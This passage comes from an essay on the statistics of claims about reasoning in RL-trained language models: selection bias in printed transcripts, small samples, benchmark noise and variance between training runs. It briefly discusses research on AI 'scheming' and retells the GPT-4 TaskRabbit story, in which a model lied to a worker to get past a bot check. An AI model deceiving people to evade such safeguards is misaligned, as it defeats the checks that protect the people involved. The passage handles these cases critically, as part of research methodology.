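"Context anxiety" depends most on interpretation. Tang and colleagues say that as the model nears its perceived token limit, it stops working carefully and guesses, because an unfinished answer gets no reward. In their example, the model is counting the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal when it writes that it will make an educated guess "given the time I've invested and the ambiguity", and it guesses 20. (The full count is 110, since any of the 11 vertical lines forms a triangle with the diagonal and any of 10 horizontal ones.) The excerpt contains no mention of a token limit and doesn't show how close the model was to one. The explanation would be easy to test,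 because the team raised the limit in steps from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during training. If the limit causes the guessing, guesses should cluster just below the current limit at each step.

All five claims also need to be checked against the base model's outputs. Tang and colleagues suggest that the swearing and self-praise come from internet forums in the pretraining data. If so, the base model may well have produced both before reinforcement learning, just as OLMo-3's base model already wrote "wait".

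### Human-like text and hidden traces

Fluent first-person text can lead readers to assume there is a mind behind it. Tang and colleagues write that their model "experiences a strategic panic" and "consciously prioritizes" a complete answer over a rigorous one. Their evidence is a sentence in the output about time invested, which people often mention to excuse a guess. The model could have produced that sentence because similar ones come before guesses in human writing, without any panic or awareness of a limit. Marjanović and colleagues are more careful. They call DeepSeek-R1's traces "thoughts" but say they don't assume any likeness to human thinking, and they warn that the human-like patterns may come largely from how DeepSeek selected its training data.

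Plain category names help because two readers can agree on whether a model "stops working and guesses" without deciding whether it was anxious. Their agreement establishes only what the model wrote. Finding out whether the writing led to the answer requires experiments.

Outsiders can't read the full reasoning traces of many leading models. OpenAI did not release the traces of o1, which is partly why DeepSeek-R1 attracted so much study. The problem remains in 2026. When Tang and colleagues compared their model's solution to one problem with those of other models, they could print only text labelled as a summary for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 522 and 1,014 tokens long. If a summary shows no false starts, readers can't tell whether the model made none or the summarizing process removed them. Even when a longer trace exists, readers of the paper see only part of it.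 GLM 5.1 used 39,192 tokens on the same problem, and the paper condenses them into a few short paragraphs, with a note that there were "multiple false starts and corrections".

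## Selection bias in published transcripts

Even when a laboratory prints a trace in full, researchers chose it from the thousands or millions the model wrote. This isn't dishonest, since a paper has room for only a few transcripts and dull ones don't interest readers. But a reader who doesn't know how the transcripts were chosen can easily mistake a rare passage for a typical one. A striking transcript can be genuine and still provide almost no evidence that training changed the model.

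### Where the choices happen

| What someone chooses | How the choice can produce a striking transcript |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Some questions and templates draw out second thoughts far more than others |
| The sample | The model answers a question many times, and somebody prints the best answer |
| The checkpoint | A behaviour may be more common for a short stretch of training |
| The training run | One run out of several shows the behaviour, and the team writes about that one |
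| The search word | A search for "wait" returns only passages that contain "wait" |
| What to publish or share | A team that saw nothing unusual has less to post, and readers pass on the most vivid passage |

The counts of "wait" by Kou and colleagues show how much the choice of prompt and checkpoint matters. After zero-RL, OLMo-3 wrote the word 17.1 times per thousand tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. On science questions from another benchmark, with five worked examples in the prompt, the rate was only 0.22. In the team's own run from Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate was 0.02 before training, 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, and 0.03 at step 400. A report that compared only step 200 with the base model would show a fourfold rise and miss the later decline.

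The choice of run matters just as much. General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B was the exception among the 18 zero-RL runs. A paper covering only that run could have reported that reinforcement learning introduces the word, and its readers would not have known about the other 17.

Searching for particular words can produce false hits and miss real cases. Kou and colleagues found seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from a zero-RL model built on Mistral-Small-24B, and none in the base model's outputs. The few genuine uses all came after the model had given its final answer, and the other matches were in garbled text. Without that context, one of the model's "But wait!" lines would look like a new habit of reflection. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, left "wait" off their list of search words because it doesn't reliably introduce a second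 look. This avoided false hits, but their search would also miss any real second look that began with "wait" and contained none of the listed phrases.

Selection at publication is the hardest kind to measure. Liu and colleagues note that several small projects claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's training within days of its release, and that all of them reported an aha moment. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a team that saw no aha moment had less reason to post, and nobody knows how many such teams there were.

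### How a search weakens the evidence

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of a model's outputs, and someone searches N of them. If the outputs are independent, the chance that none of them shows the behaviour is (1 − p)^N. The chance of finding at least one example is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that training makes the behaviour ten times as common, raising its rate from 1 in 10,000 outputs to 1 in 1,000. A search of 40,000 outputs, the size of Liu and colleagues' keyword search on base models, would find at least one example from the untrained model with probability 1 − 0.9999^40,000 = 0.98. For the trained model, the probability is almost exactly 1.

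The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Here the first hypothesis is that training raised the rate to 1 in 1,000, and the second is that training left it at 1 in 10,000. The evidence is that someone searched 40,000 of the trained model's outputs and found an example. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02.

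The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would move only from 50% to 50.5% after seeing the example.

If the researcher had instead drawn a single output at random and it had shown the behaviour, the likelihood ratio would be 0.001 ÷ 0.0001 = 10, and the same reader would move from 50% to 91%. The transcript could be identical, word for word, in the two cases. Its value as evidence depends on how many outputs the researcher searched to find it:

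| Outputs searched | Chance of an example if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 1.6 |
| 40,000 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.02 |

Readers can't tell which row applies unless they know the size of the search. DeepSeek's January report did not state how many outputs the team looked through before finding its "aha moment".

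Large searches can still be useful if the number of examples is reported. In 40,000 outputs we would expect about 4 examples at the lower rate and about 40 at the higher one, so the count would distinguish the two hypotheses very well. A paper that prints one example without the count leaves out nearly all of the information from the search. Finding no examples would also have been informative, since this has a 2% chance of happening at the lower rate and practically no chance at the higher one.

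Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so real outputs aren't fully independent. If a behaviour occurs on only a few questions, a search can miss it more easily than the formula implies. The best of 40 examples will also tend to be more impressive than the best of 4, so a vivid example is some evidence that there were many to choose from, but I doubt that anyone can judge vividness well enough to use it.

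### Putting the showcase question to the base model

On 25 January 2025, five days after DeepSeek's release, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) posted a small replication called SimpleRL-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 8,000 problems from MATH, and the model's average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. They wrote that after only a few training steps they too had seen the aha moment, "the emergence of self reflection in the model's responses", and they included an example in their post.

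Thirteen days later, Liu and colleagues published a test in which they gave the question from that example to Qwen2.5-Math-7B without any reinforcement learning. The model also went back and corrected itself.

Zeng and colleagues had chosen the question, so their critics, Liu and colleagues, couldn't search through hundreds of questions for one on which the base model happened to do well. The critics could still choose the template, the temperature and the number of attempts, and they don't report how many attempts they made. If the base model corrected itself in only 1 of 10,000 answers to this question, eight attempts would have had a 0.08% chance of producing an example, and 80 attempts a 0.8% chance. So unless the critics made very many attempts, self-correction on this question was probably more common than that before training.

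The test shows that the printed example is no evidence that reinforcement learning introduced self-correction. Training may still have changed how often the model corrects itself. For example, the trained model might do so in half its answers and the base model in one out of fifty.

Critics also select their examples. Liu and colleagues printed the base model's answer because it contained a self-correction. Alibaba complains that "qualitative cherry-picking" often masks the faults of RLVR, but illustrates its Oops moment with two traces that it picked and calls typical. Critics who claim that training made no difference also need to report how often a behavior appears.

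### DAPO's "wait a moment"

*DAPO* (2025), the paper that introduced the DAPO algorithm, similarly claims that a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B hardly ever checked or reconsidered earlier steps at the start of training but began to do so later. It supports this with one printed example, in which the model writes "wait a moment" and reconsiders.

In October 2026, Kou and colleagues judged this to be an isolated case. They had sampled answers to MATH-500 problems from the base model and the released DAPO model. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 76.4%, but both models wrote "wait" less than once per 100,000 tokens.

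The team could easily have found an example even if such answers were very rare. At every step of the run, it collected 16 answers to each of 512 questions, or 8,192 in total. If one answer in 10,000 contained "wait a moment", a single step would have a 56% chance of producing at least one, and ten steps would almost certainly produce several. To show that the behaviour had become more common, the team would have needed to search equally large samples from early and late in training and report both counts.

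Kou and colleagues' judgement also has limits. They tested the finished model on MATH-500, while the printed case may come from another checkpoint or a harder problem. A model can also reconsider a step without writing "wait". They left DAPO out of their count of 18 runs because its developers had published no MATH-500 score to check the evaluation against. One of Alibaba's two Oops traces, from another DAPO run on the same base model, also contains "wait". But the word may well be rare in both runs, since Alibaba also chose what to print.

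### Washoe, Nim and the complete record

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s over whether apes could learn language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) retells it as a warning to people who study "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The paper's argument about anecdotes applies equally well to claims about reasoning.

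Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee named Washoe to use 132 signs from American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine signs to name something new. But 132 signs can form more than 17,000 ordered pairs, and researchers of the period tended to write down the most impressive ones. Without a record of the pairs that matched nothing in sight, nobody could tell whether Washoe had named the swan or had made a fitting pair by chance.

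Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was initially enthusiastic about ape-language research. He documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers, and counted the signs. After watching hours of video, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated pleas for an orange, with no grammatical structure. The record better supported a simpler explanation, that Nim had learned to keep signing until the treat arrived. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

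Summerfield and colleagues give an example from AI of an anecdote that is also often repeated without its context. GPT-4 is widely reported to have hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to them to get past a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and the transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't check what else the researcher suggested.

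Language models differ from apes in some important ways. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI systems are improving quickly, so a negative result about this year's models may not hold for next year's. Models are also much easier to test. Washoe could see her first swan only once, but researchers can put the same question to a saved checkpoint a thousand times, and to the base model as well. If the model is open, anyone can repeat the test.

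Claims about reasoning in language models may not end as the claims about ape language did, when the supposed ability disappeared once Terrace counted. Counting has had mixed results for language models. It undermined the idea that reinforcement learning usually introduces the word "wait", but it also showed that OLMo-3 reacts to planted errors more often after training.

### When one chosen example is enough

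Selection does no harm when a trace is used only to refute a claim that a model never does something. The Oops traces, for example, refuted the claim that reflection never hurts. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of deception by language models that makes reasonable use of a single example. The researchers say they treat it as an "existence proof" and don't aim to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour is in practice.

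Summerfield and colleagues reply that even people who worry mainly about worst cases need to know whether a behaviour recurs. They compare the problem to judging a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls can show which. Similarly, one self-correction could come from a stable tendency to check work or from chance in sampling. The easiest way to find out is to run the same prompt another hundred times. If the model corrects itself in 60 of the new answers, the example shows something the model regularly does on that question. If it never does so again, the example is real but provides very little information about the model.

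Chosen examples also help explain what a category means, as long as the writer doesn't treat them as measurements. A reader will understand "the model abandons a failed approach" more quickly from a clear case than from a definition.

### Choosing and publishing examples fairly

Drawing examples at random removes most of the selection bias, but a random draw from all outputs will usually miss a rare behaviour. A better method is to search a fixed set of outputs, count every passage that qualifies, and draw the printed example at random from those passages. The team can describe this in the caption, for example, "Drawn at random from the 38 self-corrections that two readers found in 40,000 outputs at step 500. The same search of the base model's outputs found 5."

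That caption gives the base model's count and the denominator, 40,000, which readers need to interpret the 38. Kou and colleagues recommend that any report of an aha moment state how often the base model writes the reflective word. Summerfield and colleagues want anecdotes to come with the behaviour's frequency and a clear description of the circumstances in which it occurred.

Readers can run the SimpleRL-Zero test themselves if a paper prints the base model's answer beside the trained model's answer to the same question. Both models need the same settings and number of attempts, and researchers should set the rule for choosing the question before anyone reads the answers. Kou and colleagues did this for OLMo-3, using the first MATH-500 problem that the base model, the step-700 checkpoint and the final checkpoint all solved. The three traces contained "wait" 10, 16 and 36 times. The base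 model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the final checkpoint wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

Their selection rule prevented them from picking a favourite example, but it didn't make the example typical. The rule required all three checkpoints to solve the problem, so it excluded every problem on which reflection might have made an answer wrong. They also quoted the shortest qualifying sentences, which may be odder than average.

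Failures should therefore appear beside successes. Liu and colleagues printed four kinds of reflection from a base model: one that confirmed a correct answer, one that corrected a mistake, one that changed a correct x = 12 to a wrong x = 4, and one that repeated itself without reaching an answer. This is much fairer than printing only corrections. But a reader could still think each kind makes up a quarter of all reflections, so the examples need counts as well.

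The most complete remedy is to release every transcript, so that readers can draw their own samples and look for counterexamples. This may be impractical for a whole training run. DAPO allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, so a single step could produce as many as 168 million tokens. Evaluation outputs are much smaller. Kou and colleagues' study of OLMo-3's zero-RL run used 9,000 traces, two for each of 500 problems at nine checkpoints. A laboratory could publish a set of that size with its paper, including the prompts, the sampling settings and the wrong answers.

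## How much a small sample can show

Drawing outputs at random, or publishing all of them, avoids selection bias, but a small sample can still be unrepresentative by chance. It can easily miss a behaviour that the model shows quite often, or include a rare one twice.

The sample size a researcher needs depends on the claim. One clear trace is enough to show that a model can do something. Estimating how often the model does it takes dozens of traces for a rough answer and hundreds for a good one. Showing that training changed that frequency usually takes hundreds of traces from before training and hundreds from after, unless the change was very large.

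### When a sample contains no examples

The formula for the chance that a search finds nothing, (1 − p)^n, also works in reverse. To find the highest rate p that is still compatible with seeing no examples in n random traces, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample of this size would contain at least one example more than 95% of the time.

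| Traces, none with the behaviour | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is 6.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5% | 31% | 59% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | almost zero |

The 6.3% in the last column comes from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, who found reasoning shifts in 6.31% of more than a million traces. Someone who read thirty of those traces, chosen at random, would have had a 14% chance of seeing no shift and might have concluded that the models never change their approach.

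An "Aha!" moment requires a shift rate below 12.5% at every earlier checkpoint. Eight traces without a shift at one checkpoint can't establish this, because they are compatible with a rate of up to 31%. Ten such checkpoints provide 80 traces, which lower the upper bound to about 3.7% if the rate stayed the same throughout.

The same mistake is possible with correct answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a procedure that sorts maths problems by how often a small Qwen model solves them. The procedure had excluded 218 hard problems because the model earned no reward on them in at least one of five training runs. The model solved 116 of these at least once when given 128 more attempts at each. Labels such as "hard" are also unreliable when they depend on a few attempts. Chakma and colleagues called a problem hard if the model solved it at most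 10% of the time. When they drew up the list twice from 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63–73% of the problems that appeared on either list appeared on both. They project that 90% agreement would take about 242 attempts per problem.

The textbook 95% interval for a rate p observed in n traces, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when the sample is small. For 3 examples in 30 traces, it extends below zero, from −0.7% to 20.7%, and for 0 in 30 it gives exactly zero, with no margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this kind of interval when most reports of benchmark scores had no error bars. It works well for thousands of questions, because the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of smaller evaluations. With 100 questions, the 95%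 intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard software includes. If 3 of 30 traces show a behavior, the Wilson interval for its rate runs from 3.5% to 25.6%. If 30 of 300 do, it runs from 7.1% to 13.9%. With thirty traces, we can therefore tell whether a behavior is habitual or rare, but not whether its rate is 5% or 20%.

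### Counting words instead of traces

A trace can contain the same word many times, so word counts need a slightly different calculation. If occurrences are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. Setting this chance to 5% gives λ ≈ 3 again.

Kou and colleagues found no uses of "wait" in 424,454 tokens from the base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. The 95% upper bound on the word's rate is therefore 3 ÷ 424,454, or about 0.007 uses per thousand tokens (one per 141,000 tokens). At their threshold for absence, 0.05 uses per thousand tokens, we would expect about 21 uses in the sample, so the claim that the base model hardly ever writes the word is well supported.

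The trained model used "wait" four times and the base model never used it, but this doesn't show that training introduced the word. The trained model's sample was more than five times as large as the base model's, and its rate was only 0.0017 per thousand. A base model with the same rate would have had a 49% chance of producing no "wait" in its smaller sample.

Occurrences of "wait" aren't really independent, because a model that writes it once often writes it again. If the word tends to come in bursts of five, a sample with no occurrences sets an upper limit on the rate of bursts, and the limit on the rate of the word itself is five times as high. For this base model, that would be 0.035 per thousand, which is still below the threshold.

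Bursts matter more for models that use the word often. Six sets of answers from the finished OLMo-3 zero-RL model averaged 12.68 uses per thousand tokens, with a standard deviation of 1.55. The standard deviation would have been about 0.11 if each set had contained a million tokens and the occurrences had been independent. Kou and colleagues therefore resample whole problems rather than single words for ratios between checkpoints.

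### Telling 5% from 10%

Suppose a model backtracks in 5% of traces before training and 10% after it. The number of traces needed from each checkpoint to detect the difference is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning it detects a real change of this size four times out of five. Filling in the rates gives n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 432.

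| Rate before training | Rate after training | Traces needed from each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 20% | about 75 |
| 20% | 70% | about 12 |

Small samples are fine for finding large changes but nearly useless for finding a doubling of something rare. With 30 traces from each checkpoint, we would expect one or two examples before training and three after. The base model would show more examples than the trained one in 16% of such comparisons, and the two would tie in another 16%. Finding no significant change therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the rate doubled.

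Giving both checkpoints the same problems helps. Some problems tend to make any model backtrack, and comparing the checkpoints problem by problem removes much of that variation. Miller recommends this paired comparison for benchmark scores. In an example where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance. Even so, he calculates that an evaluation would need 969 questions to detect a three-point difference with 80% power.

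### Eight answers to one problem

Researchers often collect 400 traces by sampling eight answers to each of 50 problems, but these are not 400 independent observations. The eight answers to a problem are a fair sample of what the model does on that problem, but they may be very similar. For example, all eight answers to an ambiguous question may contain second thoughts, while none of the eight answers to a simple sum do. When answers are this similar, eight of them show little more about problems in general than one would.

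The standard correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per problem and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between problems. Eight answers to the same problem count as eight independent observations if ρ is 0, but only as one if ρ is 1. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so the 400 traces give about as much information as 129 independent ones. If 10% of the traces contain the behaviour, the 95% margin of error is ±5.2 points, compared with ±2.9 if all 400 were independent.

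A score is also less precise when the problems resemble one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many versions of a school maths question by changing details such as the numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

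With ρ = 0.74, the formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but it grew by a factor of 3.5. The 100-template evaluation used a large share of the available templates, so its scores varied less than the formula predicts. Once Qiu allowed for this, his prediction was almost exact. Clustering was much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where ρ was about 0.04. Even there, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

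A common remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit. Miller found that clustered errors were three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now also calculates them for repeated answers to the same question. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a similar method, resampling whole groups, on evaluations whose 40 programming tasks all came from a single project. None of the intervals contained the true score, because one project gives no information about how projects differ. He got much better intervals by estimating ρ from earlier evaluations.

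For a study of reflection, 400 problems with one answer each are usually better than 50 problems with eight answers each. Several answers per problem are useful for questions about particular problems, such as whether the model has started to solve one it used to fail.

### Benchmarks with thirty problems

A benchmark score can look more reliable than a few transcripts even when it is based on only a few problems. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model answers each problem once and gets half right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or 9.1 points, and the 95% margin of error is about ±18 points.

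Sampling more answers reduces only part of this error. Miller separates the error that comes from sampling answers from the error that comes from the choice of problems. If we assume, as he does in one example, that the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, the standard errors in points for a 30-problem test are:

| Answers per problem | From sampling answers | From having only 30 problems | Combined |
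|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

The middle column matters for claims about competition maths in general, but not for someone who only wants to know how well a model does on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gain of about 55 points is far too large for either source of error to explain, but either could explain a gain of a few points.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on small maths benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. The paper's text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, though most of the AIME figures in its main results table are between 2 and 9. It recommends at least ten evaluations on benchmarks of this size. Scores also varied with hardware, by up to 8 points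 for one model on AIME 2024 across five computing clusters.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated models that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. The starting model, a small one that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten evaluations. Open-RS2, a version trained from it, averaged 31.3%. The standard error of this 2.6-point difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 2.9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. DeepScaleR, another version, averaged 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points with a standard error of about 2.6. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that DeepScaleR had improved significantly but that most other versions of this model had not.

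The paper doubts the gains partly because they lie within the range of scores that the starting model gets from one evaluation to the next. That test is too strict. An average of ten evaluations is about three times as precise as a single one, so a real gain can lie well inside that range. The paper's results are also much more favorable for reinforcement learning on base models, which is the case that matters for claims of emergence. Three methods consistently produced significant gains there, and one of them, Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500.

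Small benchmarks are still noisy. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores of 54.2%, 50.8% and 47.5% for three models, each over four rounds of evaluation. The standard deviations between rounds were 6 to 8 points, so the one-problem gap between the top two is very weak evidence that the first model is better. On the much larger MATH benchmark, the standard deviations were below 0.6 points. The paper also notes that these figures don't measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

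### A million traces from one training run

Reinforcement learning is itself partly random. A different training seed changes which answers the model samples, and so which answers training rewards. Two runs of the same recipe therefore produce two different models. If researchers train R models and test each on n problems with K answers per problem, the variance of the average score is roughly

(variance between runs ÷ R) + (variance between problems ÷ n) + (variance between answers ÷ RnK)

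Sampling 2,000 answers to each of 500 problems from one training run gives a million traces. With the same spread of difficulty as before, the error from sampling answers is 0.04 points, and the error from the choice of problems is 1.3 points. The error from training only once is as large as it would be with a hundred traces.

Even the largest studies of reflection cover few training runs. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro collected 320,000 maths traces from a single run of a small Qwen model, sampling eight answers to each of 500 problems at 20 checkpoints and four temperatures. That is plenty to describe that run. Kou and colleagues note that the released OLMo-3 checkpoints also come from single runs, so their intervals account only for variation between sampled outputs, not between training runs. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B twice. The two runs reached 74.4% and 74.2% on MATH-500, and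 neither final model wrote "wait".

Average scores often vary little between runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) repeated GRPO three times at each of two model sizes, and the average over six maths benchmarks had a standard deviation of less than half a point. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.0 points on programming problems.

Behaviour, such as response length, can vary much more between training runs than accuracy does. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs from the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7% accuracy on five benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their responses averaged 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076, or 12%. If a team trains once with a new method and gets responses 10% longer than before, the difference could be ordinary variation between runs, even if accuracy is very stable.

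A single run can also make a method look better than it is. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a variant of GRPO with the original on AIME problems. In the main experiment, the variant scored 1.0 point higher on average accuracy and 4.4 points higher on pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right. In two further runs, the variant's average accuracy was 0.1 and 0.5 points lower than the original's, but its pass@256 was still 3.4 and 2.3 points higher.

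The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how much scores vary between runs. With a standard deviation of half a point, a handful of runs is enough to establish a two-point gain. The new method in *The Illusion of Diversity* beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points in three pairs of runs of the smaller model. Variation can be far larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% for a model fine-tuned three times with the same recipe. The weakest version failed to write its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. This was fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but with that much variation, detecting a two-point gain reliably would take about 76 runs of each method.

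A team that has trained only once can't know which of these situations it is in. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, therefore rejects any claim of a two-point accuracy gain based on a single run. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. The model scored 0.549 with one reward and 0.520 with another. When they repeated the training with other seeds, the results varied by more than this difference, so they treated the two rewards as equally good.

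Two or three runs are still a small sample. *CRAX* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks, with 20 runs per task. On two of the tasks, the first three runs agreed closely, but the next 17 contradicted them.

The problem is worse if a behaviour appears in some runs and not at all in others. There is evidence of this from pretraining. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reset the top layer of small Qwen models and continued training them, 80 times for each mix of data. The scores formed separate clusters instead of spreading around one average. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirmed the pattern in models that differed only in their random starting point. Some learned a task abruptly and others failed at it. Neither paper studied RLVR, so it is unclear how often reflection depends on the seed in this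 way.

When a claim is about a training recipe, the reasoning behind the rule of three applies to runs as well as traces. Suppose a behaviour appears in all three runs of a recipe. A recipe that produced the behaviour in only 37% of runs would still produce it in all three about one time in 20, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. If there is only one run and it shows the behaviour, the same calculation gives a rate of 5% instead of 37%.

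Kou and colleagues found that "wait" became established in only one of 18 zero-RL runs, a result with a similar margin of error. The Wilson interval for 1 in 18 is 1% to 26%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 18 runs started from only nine base models and some used the same recipe. The result is good evidence that zero-RL usually doesn't establish the word, but it could still do so in as many as a quarter of such runs.

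## What benchmark scores can show

With enough problems and several training runs, researchers can measure a gain in accuracy precisely. They still have to work out what caused it.

Accuracy has several strengths as evidence. Everyone who uses a benchmark sets the same problems, so nobody can pick the ones that favour a particular model. The score reflects failures as well as successes. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, and can give it to the base model too. Accuracy also measures right answers, which people want from reasoning. A model that writes "let me check" on every line but solves no more problems than before hasn't become better at maths. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on AIME 2024 is much better evidence of improvement than any extract from its outputs.

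A benchmark score measures only how often the model's final answers match the reference answers. It can rise because the model learned a format or became more likely to recall answers it had already seen, and neither requires new reasoning.

### The prompt behind the starting score

A gain is the final score minus the starting score, and the starting score depends heavily on how researchers prompt the base model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same five maths benchmarks in four different ways:

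| How they posed each question | Average over five benchmarks | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| In the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After four worked examples | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| In Qwen's own maths template | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| With no template at all | 38.2% | 69.0% |

The model is the same in every row. If reinforcement learning raised its average score to 45%, a team would report a gain of 45 points if it started from DeepSeek's template, but 7 points if it started from the bare question. Liu and colleagues conclude that a badly matched template can destroy a model's ability to reason, and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds it.

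"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" found that Qwen's base models answered questions more readily without a prompt template. It suggests that Qwen's developers may have pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers, so that a bare question looks like the start of a familiar document. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered more readily with a template. No single prompt is therefore fair to every base model, and the safest comparison uses the best prompt found for each.

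Published gains on MATH-500 for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B vary widely. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a 15-point gain for Oat-Zero, while Kou and colleagues' own training run gained 59 points but finished with a slightly lower score.

Fixing the first two tokens of an answer can raise a model's score about as much as reinforcement learning does. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made OLMo-3's 7-billion-parameter base model begin every answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", then continue as usual. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version that OLMo's developers had trained by zero-RL. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about as high as reinforcement learning did.

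Wang and colleagues chose these openings without looking at correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, sampled 16 answers after each on 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often. They also found that reinforcement learning had made the same openings more common. In OLMo-3, the opening's probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text, so much of the gain in these runs came from starting the answer differently.

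### How the program reads the answer

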